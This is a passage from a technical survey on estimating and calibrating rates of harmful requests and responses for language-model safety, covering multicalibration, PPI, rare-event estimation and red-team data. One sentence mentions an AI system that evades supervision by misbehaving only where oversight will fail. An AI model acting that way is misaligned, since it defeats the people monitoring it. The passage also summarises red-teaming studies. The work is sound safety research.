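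| PopQA → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.461 | 0.459 | 0.323 | 0.337 |
| PopQA → TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.319 | 0.271 | 0.208 | 0.212 |

Histogram binning was worse than no correction in five of the twelve directions, and topic groups were worse in three. Reasoning groups, alone or with topics, were worse in one, from PopQA to MMLU. All of these failures involved PopQA. The model answered 83% of MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of PopQA questions. Its confident answers on PopQA are often wrong, so a correction fitted there lowers high confidence scores, even on MMLU, where most answers are right.

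Reasoning groups transferred better than topics in all twelve directions. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that topics found in one set of questions may describe another set poorly, while a diagnostic question keeps its meaning. For example, expressed uncertainty can signal a likely mistake in both trivia and law. Adding topics to the reasoning groups usually made the transferred scores slightly worse.

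Even when a correction transferred usefully to another dataset, it often helped much less than one fitted on new labels. The correction with both families reduced the PopQA score from 0.382 to 0.259 when fitted on MMLU, but to 0.109 when fitted on PopQA itself. A provider that moves from red-team data to ordinary traffic could face a change in base rate at least as large. Detommaso and colleagues also warn that their guarantees cover prompts distributed like the calibration data, not prompts written by an adversary.

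### Production models at Meta

The largest deployment in this literature is at Meta, where the correction described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) runs on hundreds of models and produces more than a million predictions per second. Engineers who worked with the researchers struggled to define groups, so users of MCGrad only have to list the features that matter. MCGrad trains a sequence of small decision trees on these features and the current scores, uses the trees to correct the scores, and repeats the process with the corrected scores as input. It stops when another round would raise the loss on validation data, and it leaves the original scores unchanged if the first round would do so.

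Offline, Tax and colleagues compared it with other methods on 11 public data sets with between 11,079 and 3.2 million cases. The original model was always a logistic regression. They measured the worst group's error relative to sampling noise, as Guy and colleagues had proposed. One comparison used a large collection of automatically generated groups and the other used fewer than 15 named groups per data set. The average reductions were:

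| Method | Generated groups | Named groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Boosted trees with named groups as input | 11.9% | 51% |
| Patching | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

Patching and the second method received the named groups as input, which explains why they did so much better on those groups than on the generated ones. MCGrad received only the features behind the groups and still had the largest average reduction in both columns. Its reductions ranged from 3% on MEPS to 93% on the largest data set. It was also much faster when there were many groups, taking about 20 microseconds per prediction with 1,000 groups, compared with about 5,000 for patching.

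The online evidence comes from Looper, a Meta platform that tests new versions of a model on live traffic. Tax and colleagues took 27 models that already used Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to the scores, and tested each against a version with MCGrad. The MCGrad version was significantly better in 24 cases and replaced the old one. In those 24, it also improved the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well scores rank positive cases above the rest. The improvement ranged from 1.4% to 33.4% for the four models with exact figures. Platt scaling does not change the order of the cases, so this gain must come from corrections that differ between kinds of case.

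On a second platform, Tax and colleagues evaluated production models on test data with and without MCGrad, using 120 models in one period and 65 in a later one. The ECE improved for 86% of the models in both periods, with median reductions of 54% and 58%. These models had no earlier calibration step, so ordinary recalibration might have achieved much of this improvement. For the tenth of models with the worst results, the ECE rose by at least 8% in the first period and at least 26% in the second. When Tax and colleagues inspected a sample of these, they mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test sets from clearly different populations. Some of these failures are therefore of the same kind as those in the transfer tests.

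The production figures show that the correction usually improves predictions overall, but they don't measure calibration within groups. The evidence about groups comes from the public data sets.

Hansen and colleagues observed that isotonic regression is often competitive and that users may have to trade accuracy for multicalibration. Tax and colleagues point out that their own results contradict both observations. The starting models explain part of the difference. On the public data, MCGrad's decision trees can learn combinations of features that the starting logistic regression misses, so MCGrad partly acts as a better model. That does not explain the results on Looper, where the original models were already boosted decision trees. The methods also differ. MCGrad has strong safeguards against overfitting, while the algorithms that Hansen and colleagues tested needed a long search for good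 settings.

### A safety score checked only as a whole

Work on safety scores has so far paid more attention to overall calibration than to groups. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate the probability that another model's unfinished response will turn out unsafe. The estimate uses the writing model's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word), including the tokens it did not choose. For training, the writing model finishes each partial response 16 times, and a judge model labels the results. The target is the fraction labeled unsafe, so 4 unsafe results out of 16 give a target of 0.25.

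The evaluation covered three language models and 1,000 prompts from each of three safety data sets, using scores computed after the first ten tokens of each response. Across the nine combinations of model and data set, ProbGuard averaged a Brier score of 0.029 and an ECE of 0.037. The best of 13 alternatives, a version of Qwen3Guard that monitors responses as they are generated, averaged 0.142 and 0.131. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in every combination and the lowest ECE in all but one.

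These Brier scores are not comparable with those for BeaverTails, because the target here is a probability instead of a yes-or-no outcome, so a perfect predictor would score close to zero. The comparison favours ProbGuard, because its developers trained it on this kind of target, while most of the alternatives classify the text written so far. The same researchers also trained the judge that produced the targets. In one test, its labels matched the data set's own on 94.3% of the responses.

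Huang and colleagues do not report calibration by type of harm, language or any other overlapping group. Their results by data set suggest that these groups would be worth checking. For the language model Llama3-8B, the ECE was 0.028 on one set of prompts and 0.099 on another, so the size of the error depends on the kind of prompt.

### How the results compare with the worst-case theory

Corrections produced useful gains with far fewer labels than the bounds require. On BeaverTails, Fedorova and colleagues had fewer than 11,000 examples in total for building groups, fitting and validation, while the bound for patching at a summed error of 0.05 is about 1.28 billion. But these experiments started with informative scores and only a few dozen groups, conditions far easier than the worst case.

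The units also differ, because the experiments measure errors among a group's own members. If a topic has 5% of cases and a squared error of 0.010, its summed error is at most 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. That is a tenth of the tolerance in the bound, even though the topic's scores could typically be off by 10 points.

Patching often worked better than the game methods, even though the game methods need far fewer labels in theory. In the tabular experiments of Hansen and colleagues, the two differed significantly in 24 of 30 cases, and patching was better in 17 of those 24. On images and text, patching matched or beat the game methods every time. The game methods were less sensitive to their settings, which matters to a provider that cannot run a long search for good ones.

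The guarantee that patching does not reduce accuracy assumes true rates and a fixed original model, and it can fail with limited data. MEPS is an extreme case. By Tax and colleagues' count, about 17% of its cases have the outcome, so always predicting "no" would be about 83% accurate. Accuracy after patching was hardly better, at 83.5%.

The experimental results are consistent with the theory on the need for data. MCGrad barely improved the worst group on the smallest of its 11 data sets but nearly eliminated the measured error on the largest. The damage from reusing training labels on the credit card data is also consistent with the risk of overfitting described in the theory.

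## Small groups and rare harms

Most of these experiments involved common outcomes. In ordinary traffic, harmful requests are usually much rarer, so a small group may have almost no harmful cases to learn from. Suppose a provider has 40,000 labelled requests drawn at random from the traffic it wants to score, which avoids the complications of red-team data.

### A score of zero for everyone

With 40,000 labels, the ε⁻³ rate suggests a multicalibration error of about 40,000^(−1/3) ≈ 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms. But a predictor that gives every request a score of 0 needs no labels, and its error is never larger than the base rate. All requests fall into the bin at 0, so for any group g

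Σᵥ |E[g(X) · 1{p(X) = v} · (p(X) − Y)]| = |E[g(X) · (0 − Y)]| = E[g(X) · Y]

E[g(X) · Y] ≤ E[Y] = base rate

The second line holds because g(X) is at most 1. If fewer than 3% of requests are harmful, the provider can therefore meet the guarantee by predicting that nothing is harmful. Requiring a low swap error, multiaccuracy error or overall calibration error instead does not help, because with only one bin the same inequality bounds all three.

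Many harms occur at rates far below 3%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often four OpenAI models produced nine kinds of disallowed content in real ChatGPT conversations. The rates ranged from 0.1 per 100,000 responses for extremism to 110 per 100,000 for sexual content. The rates of harmful requests could be considerably higher, because models refuse many such requests. But even for sexual content, the request rate would have to be about 27 times the response rate to reach 3%.

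A useful tolerance must be a fraction of the base rate. At that scale, the ε⁻³ formula is too pessimistic for the population as a whole, because observed rates vary less when the outcome is rare. If the base rate is 0.1%, about 40 of the 40,000 requests would be harmful, and the observed rate would typically be off by √(0.001/40,000) ≈ 0.00016, or about a sixth of the base rate. The provider can therefore make a reasonable forecast for its traffic as a whole, but forecasts for individual groups are harder because each group contains only some of the 40 harmful cases.

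### What 200 labels can show

If a sample of n requests contains no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At that rate, the chance of finding none is (1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 5%. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three. Finding no harmful requests among 200 is therefore compatible with a true rate of 1.5%.

Estimating a rate takes more labels than limiting it. For the estimate to be within a quarter of a true rate r with 95% confidence, the provider needs about

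n = 1.96² · (1 − r) / (0.25² · r)

labels. For rare outcomes this works out at about 61 harmful cases, whatever the rate, so the number of labels depends on how long it takes to find 61. With 40,000 labels spread evenly over 200 cells, each cell has 200:

| True rate in the cell | Harmful cases expected among 200 | Chance of finding none | Typical error relative to the rate | Labels needed to be within a quarter |
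|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | Almost 0% | 21% | 553 |
| 1% | 2 | 13% | 70% | 6,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% | 220% | 61,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 98% | 710% | 615,000 |

If the rate is 0.1% everywhere, about 164 of the 200 cells will have no harmful cases, 33 will have one, and three or so will have more. The observed rates will be 0%, 0.5% or at least 1%, none of them close to the true rate. A cell with no harmful cases could have a true rate of up to 1.5%, and a cell with one could have a rate anywhere from 0.01% to 2.8%. To be 95% confident about every empty cell at once, the provider would have to raise the limit from 1.5% to about 4%. The general per-cell guarantee of Shabat and colleagues is even looser. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it allows an error of 1/√200, or about 7 percentage points, because it must also cover rates near one half.

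Even 200 labels from a cell can show that it is much worse than the rest. Suppose one cell has a rate of 2% and the others have 0.1%. If the provider investigates every cell with three or more harmful cases, it will catch the bad one 76% of the time, with only about a one-in-five chance of also flagging at least one normal cell. The labels are therefore more useful for detecting gross errors than for producing scores.

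Replacing the zeros with small positive numbers does not add information. Williams and colleagues use Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates a rate from K harmful cases among N as (K + ½)/(N + 1). The extra half case makes little difference to estimates from their samples, the largest of which has about 700,000 responses. But if 200 cells with 200 labels each contain 40 harmful cases in total, smoothing adds the equivalent of 100 more and raises the average estimated rate from 0.10% to 0.35%.

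Even a very large sample can be too small to reveal rare harms once it is divided into groups. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to find it in those 700,000 responses. They assumed that the audit reliably detects anything that occurs at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The required rate was about 0.003%, or 20 expected occurrences. A group with 1% of the traffic would have only 7,000 of the responses, which raises the required rate within that group to about 0.29%. This is higher than any of the rates they report for the nine kinds of disallowed content.

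These calculations also assume that the labels are right. Epping and Caplin (2026) explain in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that people tend to overlook positives when positives are rare. If labellers miss 30% of harmful requests, finding none among 200 is compatible with a rate of up to 2.1% instead of 1.5%. False alarms matter even more, because wrongly labelling one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful would double a measured rate of 0.1%. Epping and Caplin ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the images were positive and labellers received feedback on a set of images that was either 20% or 50% positive. They recommend adjusting the share of positives in the feedback set, asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and recalibrating those probabilities before use.

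### Merging groups

The simplest remedy is to estimate rates for fewer groups. If the provider merges its 200 cells into ten, each has 4,000 labels and, at a harm rate of 0.1%, about four harmful cases. The typical error falls from 220% of the rate to 50%, and finding no harmful cases in a group would put an upper bound of 0.075% on its rate. But a single group with all 40,000 labels would still have fewer than the 61,000 needed to estimate the rate to within a quarter of its true value.

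*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* gives a better rate, ε⁻², for a few fixed groups. Even at that rate, the error is about 0.005, which is five times a base rate of 0.1%. Limiting the number of groups therefore does not make the general guarantee informative for harms this rare.

A provider that merges groups assumes it can ignore the differences between them. If two equally large groups have harm rates of 0.02% and 0.18%, a score of 0.1% is correct for the merged group, but it is five times the true rate for the first and just over half the true rate for the second. The provider cannot easily detect this difference with 200 labels from each group, because the most likely result is no harmful cases in either.

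### Choosing which requests to label

A provider that can choose requests before labelling them can give small groups more than their share of the labels. Suppose one large group has 90% of the traffic, ten small groups have 1% each, and the harm rate is 0.1% in all of them. A random sample of 40,000 requests gives the large group about 36,000 labels and each small group about 400. Dividing the labels equally gives every group about 3,600. This cuts the typical error in each small group from 0.16 to 0.05 percentage points, but it triples the error for all traffic because the large group now has a tenth as many labels. The best division depends on whether the provider cares more about the error for all traffic or the error in its worst group.

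The provider can also sample more heavily where harm is most likely, then correct for this by weighting each labelled case by the inverse of its selection probability. The estimates are unbiased if these probabilities are known and every item has some chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues use this method at Pinterest, where a machine-learning model directs each day's sample toward risky and widely seen content. They use one daily sample for all segments of the platform, which saves labels, but a small segment still receives few labels unless the sampling favours it.

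An invented example shows how much this can help. A group has a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier flags 10,000 requests, including 800 of the harmful ones, so the rate is 8% among flagged requests and 0.02% among the rest. With 4,000 labels:

| Sampling method | Flagged requests labelled | Other requests labelled | Typical error relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
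| At random | 40 | 3,960 | 50% |
| Best division | 650 | 3,350 | 27% |

The best division of labels gives each part a number proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from about 14,000 random labels. Nearly all the harmful cases in the sample come from the flagged part, but 84% of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged part. Each harmful case found there represents about 300 requests, so one case moves the estimate by 0.03 percentage points, almost a third of the true rate. Oversampling can therefore reduce the number of labels needed to measure harm that the classifier detects, but not harm that it misses.

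### Pulling small groups toward a common mean

Hierarchical models treat the rates of different groups as related, so that a group with few labels can borrow from the others. In the simplest version,

shrunk rate = w · observed rate + (1 − w) · common mean

w = τ² / (τ² + v)

Here v is the sampling variance of the group's observed rate, and τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups. A group with many labels has a small v, so the adjustment, called shrinkage, leaves its rate close to the observed one.

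Suppose the common mean is 0.1%, the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and each group has 200 labels. Then v is about five times τ², and w is 1/6. The estimated rate is 0.08% instead of zero for a group with no harmful cases, and 0.17% instead of 0.5% for a group with one. The typical error across groups falls from 0.22 percentage points to 0.09. Using the common mean for every group would already reduce it to 0.10, so nearly all the benefit comes from the other groups' labels rather than a group's own 200.

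Shrinkage is widely used in medicine, where clinical trials often have too few patients in each subgroup. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites simulations in which shrinkage substantially reduced the average squared error across subgroups. The paper also distinguishes models that divide patients by one characteristic at a time from models that include all the divisions jointly. Joint models suit a provider whose groups overlap, since they can estimate the effects of language, channel and account age together.

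A lower average error does not protect every group. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the exact condition under which shrinkage reduces a particular group's expected squared error:

(1 − w)² · (common mean − true rate)² < (1 − w²) · v

The left side is the squared error from pulling the group's estimate toward the wrong value, and the right side is the reduction in noise. In the example, shrinkage reduces error for groups with true rates between about 0.01% and 0.9%. A group with a true rate of 2%, the one the provider most needs to find, would on average get an estimate of 0.42%, and its typical error would rise from 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points.

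The method assumes that, before seeing the labels, the provider has no reason to expect a higher rate in one group than in another. This is doubtful for a group of new accounts that send code through the API. The provider also has to estimate τ² from the data. With 200 groups of 200 labels each, and no harmful case in most groups, chance variation in that estimate is at least as large as τ² itself, so the amount of shrinkage is partly a guess.

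### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

A language model can label far more requests than people can. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to label all of their roughly 1.3 million conversations. They compared forecasts with later measurements made by the same graders, so agreement does not show that the labels were right.

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses a small human-labelled sample to correct the machine's errors. If F is the machine label and Y the human one,

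estimated rate = average of F over N unlabelled cases + average of (Y − F) over n labelled cases

The estimate is unbiased however poor the machine is. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, give its variance as

Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n

Human labels alone have a variance of Var(Y)/n. When N is very large, PPI is therefore better only if Y − F varies less than Y, which is hard to achieve when harm is rare:

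| Rate of harm | Harmful cases that the machine catches | Harmless cases that it flags | Variance compared with human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 0.60 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.1% | 1.20 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.01% | 0.30 |

The machine in the middle row is right 99.9% of the time, but using it makes the estimate worse because its false alarms are as common as the harm. Reducing its false alarms to one in 10,000 makes each human label as informative as more than three human labels used without the machine.

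An extension called PPI++ multiplies the machine's contribution by a factor λ, which is near zero for uninformative machine labels and larger for good ones. With the ideal λ of 0.44, even the machine in the middle row would reduce the variance by 35%. But the provider has to estimate λ from the human labels, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors in this estimate can outweigh the benefit. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between human and machine labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or 0.07 for 200 human labels. In a version that estimates λ on one half of the labels and applies it to the other, the threshold is 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.10.

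The machine in the middle row has a correlation of 0.60, well above both thresholds, but rare yes-or-no labels are far from normally distributed. Mani and colleagues also give an exact formula for the variance of the split version, which holds for any kind of label. For this machine and 200 human labels, the formula gives a variance about seven times that of human labels alone. Most halves of the sample contain no harmful case that the machine flagged, so the estimate of λ is close to zero. In a half that contains one, the estimate is about 5.6. According to the formula, PPI++ starts to help at around 3,600 labels. Keeping λ between 0 and 1 or estimating one λ for many groups would prevent the worst of these errors.

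Standard errors can also be misleadingly small. In about two thirds of samples of 200, neither the human nor the machine would label anything as harmful. Plain PPI then returns the machine's uncorrected rate of 0.18%, nearly twice the true rate, with a standard error close to zero. Mani and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in data on protein structures. The PPI++ intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time when they used 20 labels and didn't split the sample.

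A correction for a single group needs human labels from that group. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) applied PPI separately to each political camp, using only that camp's annotated posts to correct the classifier. This is practical for a few camps, but 200 cells would bring back the problem of 200 labels per cell.

Li and Ignatiadis combine PPI with shrinkage. They correct each group's estimate with its own labels, then pull it toward the machine's average for that group instead of toward one common mean. If the machine's average is ten times higher in one group than in another, the estimates can keep much of that difference. They choose the amount of shrinkage by estimating the resulting error across all groups. In experiments on simulated and real data, their method did better than human labels alone and PPI++. It works best when the machine's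 average is close to the true rate in each group, a condition that multiaccurate scores meet. A provider whose scores are already right on average in a group could estimate the group's rate from them without new labels, but it would need labels to confirm that the scores are right on average.

The cases that people label also don't have to be a random sample. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) choose among several machine labellers with different costs and send cases to people more often when the machine labels are uncertain, within one budget. They then reweight the results to keep the estimate unbiased. Most uses of PPI in AI evaluation assume that the choice of cases does not depend on earlier results, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes. A provider that labels more cases from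 a group after finding harm there needs one of the newer methods that allow for this.

### Harms too rare for any sample

Some failures are so rare that even labeling all available data by machine may not reveal one. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists estimating probabilities too small for random sampling as an open problem. One reason it gives is that an AI system trying to evade human supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where supervision will fail.

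Most work on this problem concerns how often a model responds badly, not how often users make harmful requests. A model's responses are partly random, so researchers can send the same request many times and measure the probability of a bad response, even when it is low. But whether a request is harmful under the rule is not random, so these methods cannot fill the empty cells in a table of harmful-request rates.

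In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request at random, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests.

Angell and colleagues measured such probabilities with fewer answers by altering the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version counts as one thousandth of an answer. Pinterest applies the same reweighting to content. Their method matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the answers,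 and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the unsafe version must produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request is a poor guide to similar requests.

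In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare behaviour using only the model's responses. They work in stages, each time keeping the prompts that produced the most extreme responses and generating similar prompts from them. If three stages each keep the top tenth, and 30% of the final sample exceeds the chosen limit, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.0003. They tested this on extremely long and repetitive responses, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. Their prompts come from an artificial random process, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

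Forecasting goes further and predicts risks for more requests than anyone has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. The greatest risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest p, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. They transform p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in the evaluation:

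log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

The line then gives the score to expect for the most dangerous query among n, where the share is 1/n.

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the worst query's −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a p of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 1,000. In base 10, −log p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 3/4. For the worst of 10,000 queries, −log p should then be 2.25, or p = 0.6%, and for the worst of 100,000 it should be 1.69, or p = 2%. The forecast depends heavily on the few highest values of p in the test. If the worst query in the test had a p of 1 in 2,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 2% to 0.6%.

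Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a separate test, they forecast the chance that at least one response in the whole deployment would match a specific harmful text. With 1,000 queries, these forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

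A provider can use a forecast of this quality as a warning that a failure is likely to appear at scale, but it is too rough to predict the number of failures. Jones and colleagues did not test extrapolation over more than three orders of magnitude, because checking the result would have required too many queries. They also assumed that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they note that real adversaries may change their queries in response to the model. The forecasts do not include uncertainty estimates.

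## From red-team data to harmful-request rates in real use

The estimates for rare harms assumed that a provider labels random requests from its own traffic. Before a release there is no traffic to sample, and afterwards most labels go to plainly harmless requests. Red-team data contain far more harmful cases per label, but their rate of harm reflects what testers chose to ask and how often, not how users behave. A score built on these data may therefore be wrong about how often harm will occur in use.

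### What red-team data sample

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a large early red-team dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers asked 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation, and the workers made 38,961 attempts on twelve versions of the assistant. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, and 46% of the attempts were on a single version, because the researchers wanted training data from it. At each turn the worker saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one, which doubled the opportunities to find a failure. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some saved time by repeating one request with small changes.

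The labels describe how each attempt turned out. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and asked workers to rate their own success from 0 to 4. These ratings give an attack success rate of about 35%. If someone labelled the requests instead of the outcomes, the share of harmful requests would mostly reflect the workers' instructions.

The data also have gaps. The models were trained partly on computer code, but no worker tried to misuse their coding ability. In their own informal tests, the researchers found successful kinds of attack that are missing from the data.

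No analysis can recover the rate of harmful requests in real use from red-team data alone. Suppose two identical assistants have different users, and 0.1% of requests to one are harmful, compared with 1% of requests to the other. The same red-team workers, given the same instructions, would produce the same attempts on both.

### Changing the base rate

A provider can add harmless requests to its red-team attempts, for example until half of the labelled requests are harmful. A score calibrated on this set is calibrated for a base rate of 50%, which the provider chose. Bayes' rule converts the score to another base rate:

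new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in the new population / odds of harm in the old one)

A score of 0.60 means odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The odds of harm are 1 at a base rate of 50% and about 0.001 at a base rate of 0.1%. The new odds are therefore about 0.0015, which is a probability of 0.15%. Higher scores also shrink a great deal:

| Score at a base rate of 50% | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
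| 0.60 | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| 0.90 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9% |

The conversion needs the new base rate. It also assumes that harmful requests look the same in both populations, and that harmless requests do too, so only the proportions differ.

If that assumption held, the provider could estimate the missing rate from unlabelled traffic. Suppose a filter flags 80% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones in the labelled set, and 1.079% of all requests in real traffic. The base rate r then satisfies 0.80r + 0.01(1 − r) = 0.01079, so r is 0.1%. However, if the filter flags 0.9% of harmless requests in real traffic, r is 0.23%, and if it flags 1.1%, the equation gives a negative rate. The method works only if the provider knows the false-alarm rate in real traffic very precisely.

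The assumption usually fails for harmless requests, because people who build a balanced set tend to choose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Suppose 30% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones in the set score 0.60. In ordinary traffic most harmless requests are obviously innocent, so perhaps only 0.1% of them score 0.60. If 30% of harmful requests still do, a harmful request is 300 times as likely as a harmless one to get this score, instead of 1.5 times. At a base rate of 0.1%, a request that scores 0.60 then has a 23% chance of being harmful, instead of 0.15%.

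### A guarantee for a different mix of requests

The usual alternative is to assume that the mix of requests changes while the rate of harm for each kind of request stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The density ratio w(X) is a kind of request's share of real use divided by its share of the evaluation data. If requests for medical advice make up 4% of real use and 1% of the evaluation data, their density ratio is 4.

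Under this assumption, a multiaccurate predictor comes with a guarantee for real use. Suppose the density ratio is never above W. Then g(X) = w(X)/W lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as an auditor. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Weighting each case by w turns the evaluation mix into the real one, so the average of p(X) − Y in real use equals the average of w(X) · (p(X) − Y) in the evaluation data.
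2. Since w = W · g, this is W times the average of g(X) · (p(X) − Y).
3. If g is among the auditors and the multiaccuracy error is at most ε, the average score in real use differs from the harmful-request rate by at most Wε.

Multicalibration with error ε implies the same bound. An invented example shows why W matters:

| Kind of request | Share of evaluation data | Share of real use | Density ratio | Score | True rate |
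|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles an attack | 90% | 1% | 0.011 | 60% | 60% |
| Ordinary | 10% | 99% | 9.9 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The score for ordinary requests is half a percentage point too high. In the evaluation data this contributes an error of 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.0005, too small for any realistic audit to detect. In real use the predictor forecasts a rate of 1.19% when the true rate is 0.70%. This error of 0.49 percentage points is 9.9 times the error in the evaluation data, as the bound allows.

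The bound quickly becomes useless. With W = 50 and ε = 0.03, it allows an error of up to 1.5, but a forecast of a rate can't be off by more than 1. To limit the error to a quarter of a 0.1% base rate, the provider would need ε = 0.000005. That would require ε⁻², or 40 billion, labels, plus more to account for the number of auditors.

A result from Ye and Li shows where such values of W come from. Weighting each case by a non-negative auditor h defines a new population, whose error is at most the original error divided by the average of h. If h is membership in a group with 2% of the evaluation data, the new population is that group alone, and its error can be up to 50 times as large as the original. The same bound applies to a provider whose real traffic resembles only 2% of its evaluation data.

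The family of auditors may also not include the true density ratio. The error bound then gains a term for the distance between the true ratio and the closest available one. An approximation that is off by 0.02 on average, which is small relative to the average density ratio of 1, could add 2 percentage points to the error, or 20 times a base rate of 0.1%.

For accuracy to transfer to a group such as English API requests, the family must also contain the density ratio multiplied by membership in that group. Ye and Li prove that a predictor that is accurate for all such products stays accurate on the groups in the new population, up to the same kind of approximation error.

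### One predictor for many populations

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, introduced this use of multicalibration. With propensity weighting, the standard method, an analyst must train a model for each new population to distinguish its cases from the labelled ones, convert the model's output into density ratios, and weight the labelled cases by them. Kim and colleagues showed that if a single predictor is accurate for a whole class of density ratios, its average score in any target population is nearly as close to the truth as the best weighted estimate from that class. The analyst then needs only unlabelled cases from the target. Although they use the word multicalibration, their result requires only multiaccuracy, as *HappyMap* (2023) also notes.

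Their main test used two US health surveys linked to death records. The labelled source had 20,050 adults, of whom 27.67% died within 15 years. In the target survey, with 19,738 adults, the rate was 17.57%. These are the errors in percentage points, where a positive number means that the estimate was too high:

| Method | All adults | Ages 18 to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Source average, no adjustment | 10.10 | 1.57 |
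| Propensity weighting | 2.37 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | 1.11 | 6.03 |
| Random forest trained on weighted data | 0.35 | 5.18 |
| Random forest with multiaccuracy correction | 0.52 | 1.76 |

For all adults, the corrected predictor came within about half a point without training on the target survey. Most of the improvement over the source average came from using a predictor at all, since the uncorrected random forest was already within 1.11 points.

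The result is much less encouraging for the youngest group, which is the closest thing in this experiment to a rare harm. Only 2.23% of this group died, so an error of 1.76 percentage points is 79% of the true rate. Propensity weighting, by contrast, was almost exactly right for this group.

Kim and colleagues also simulated increasingly extreme shifts, using a Pew Research Center collection of 31,319 online interviews to estimate how many people had voted in 2014. Propensity-weighted estimates stayed nearly unbiased but varied widely. Cutting off extreme weights reduced the variation but added bias. A predictor corrected with linear regression continued to have low error, while one corrected with decision trees did well only if a decision tree had also generated the shift.

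Decision trees did best in Ye and Li's simulations because the shifts were nonlinear. They recommend choosing auditors that match the expected shift, and using flexible ones such as trees when the provider knows little about it. A provider with unlabelled traffic can learn more about the shift by comparing real requests with its evaluation data.

### How many labels remain after weighting

The variation in Kim and colleagues' weighted estimates has a simple cause. If a few labelled cases receive most of the weight, the estimate depends mostly on those cases. The usual rough measure is the effective sample size:

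effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With n labels and density ratios up to W, the effective sample size can be as low as n/W. If W is 50, 10,000 red-team labels could be only as informative as 200 labels from a random sample of real use. In the example with two kinds of request, 10,000 labels are about as informative as 1,020 random ones, because nearly all the information about real use comes from the 1,000 ordinary requests.

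Published data suggest that real density ratios can be larger still. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, sorted dialogues from several sources into 20 clusters by topic. The sources included 3,767 red-team dialogues from Anthropic and 3,165 real dialogues that users had flagged because the system behaved badly. Five of the clusters show how different the two are:

| Topic | Anthropic red team | Flagged by real users | Density ratio |
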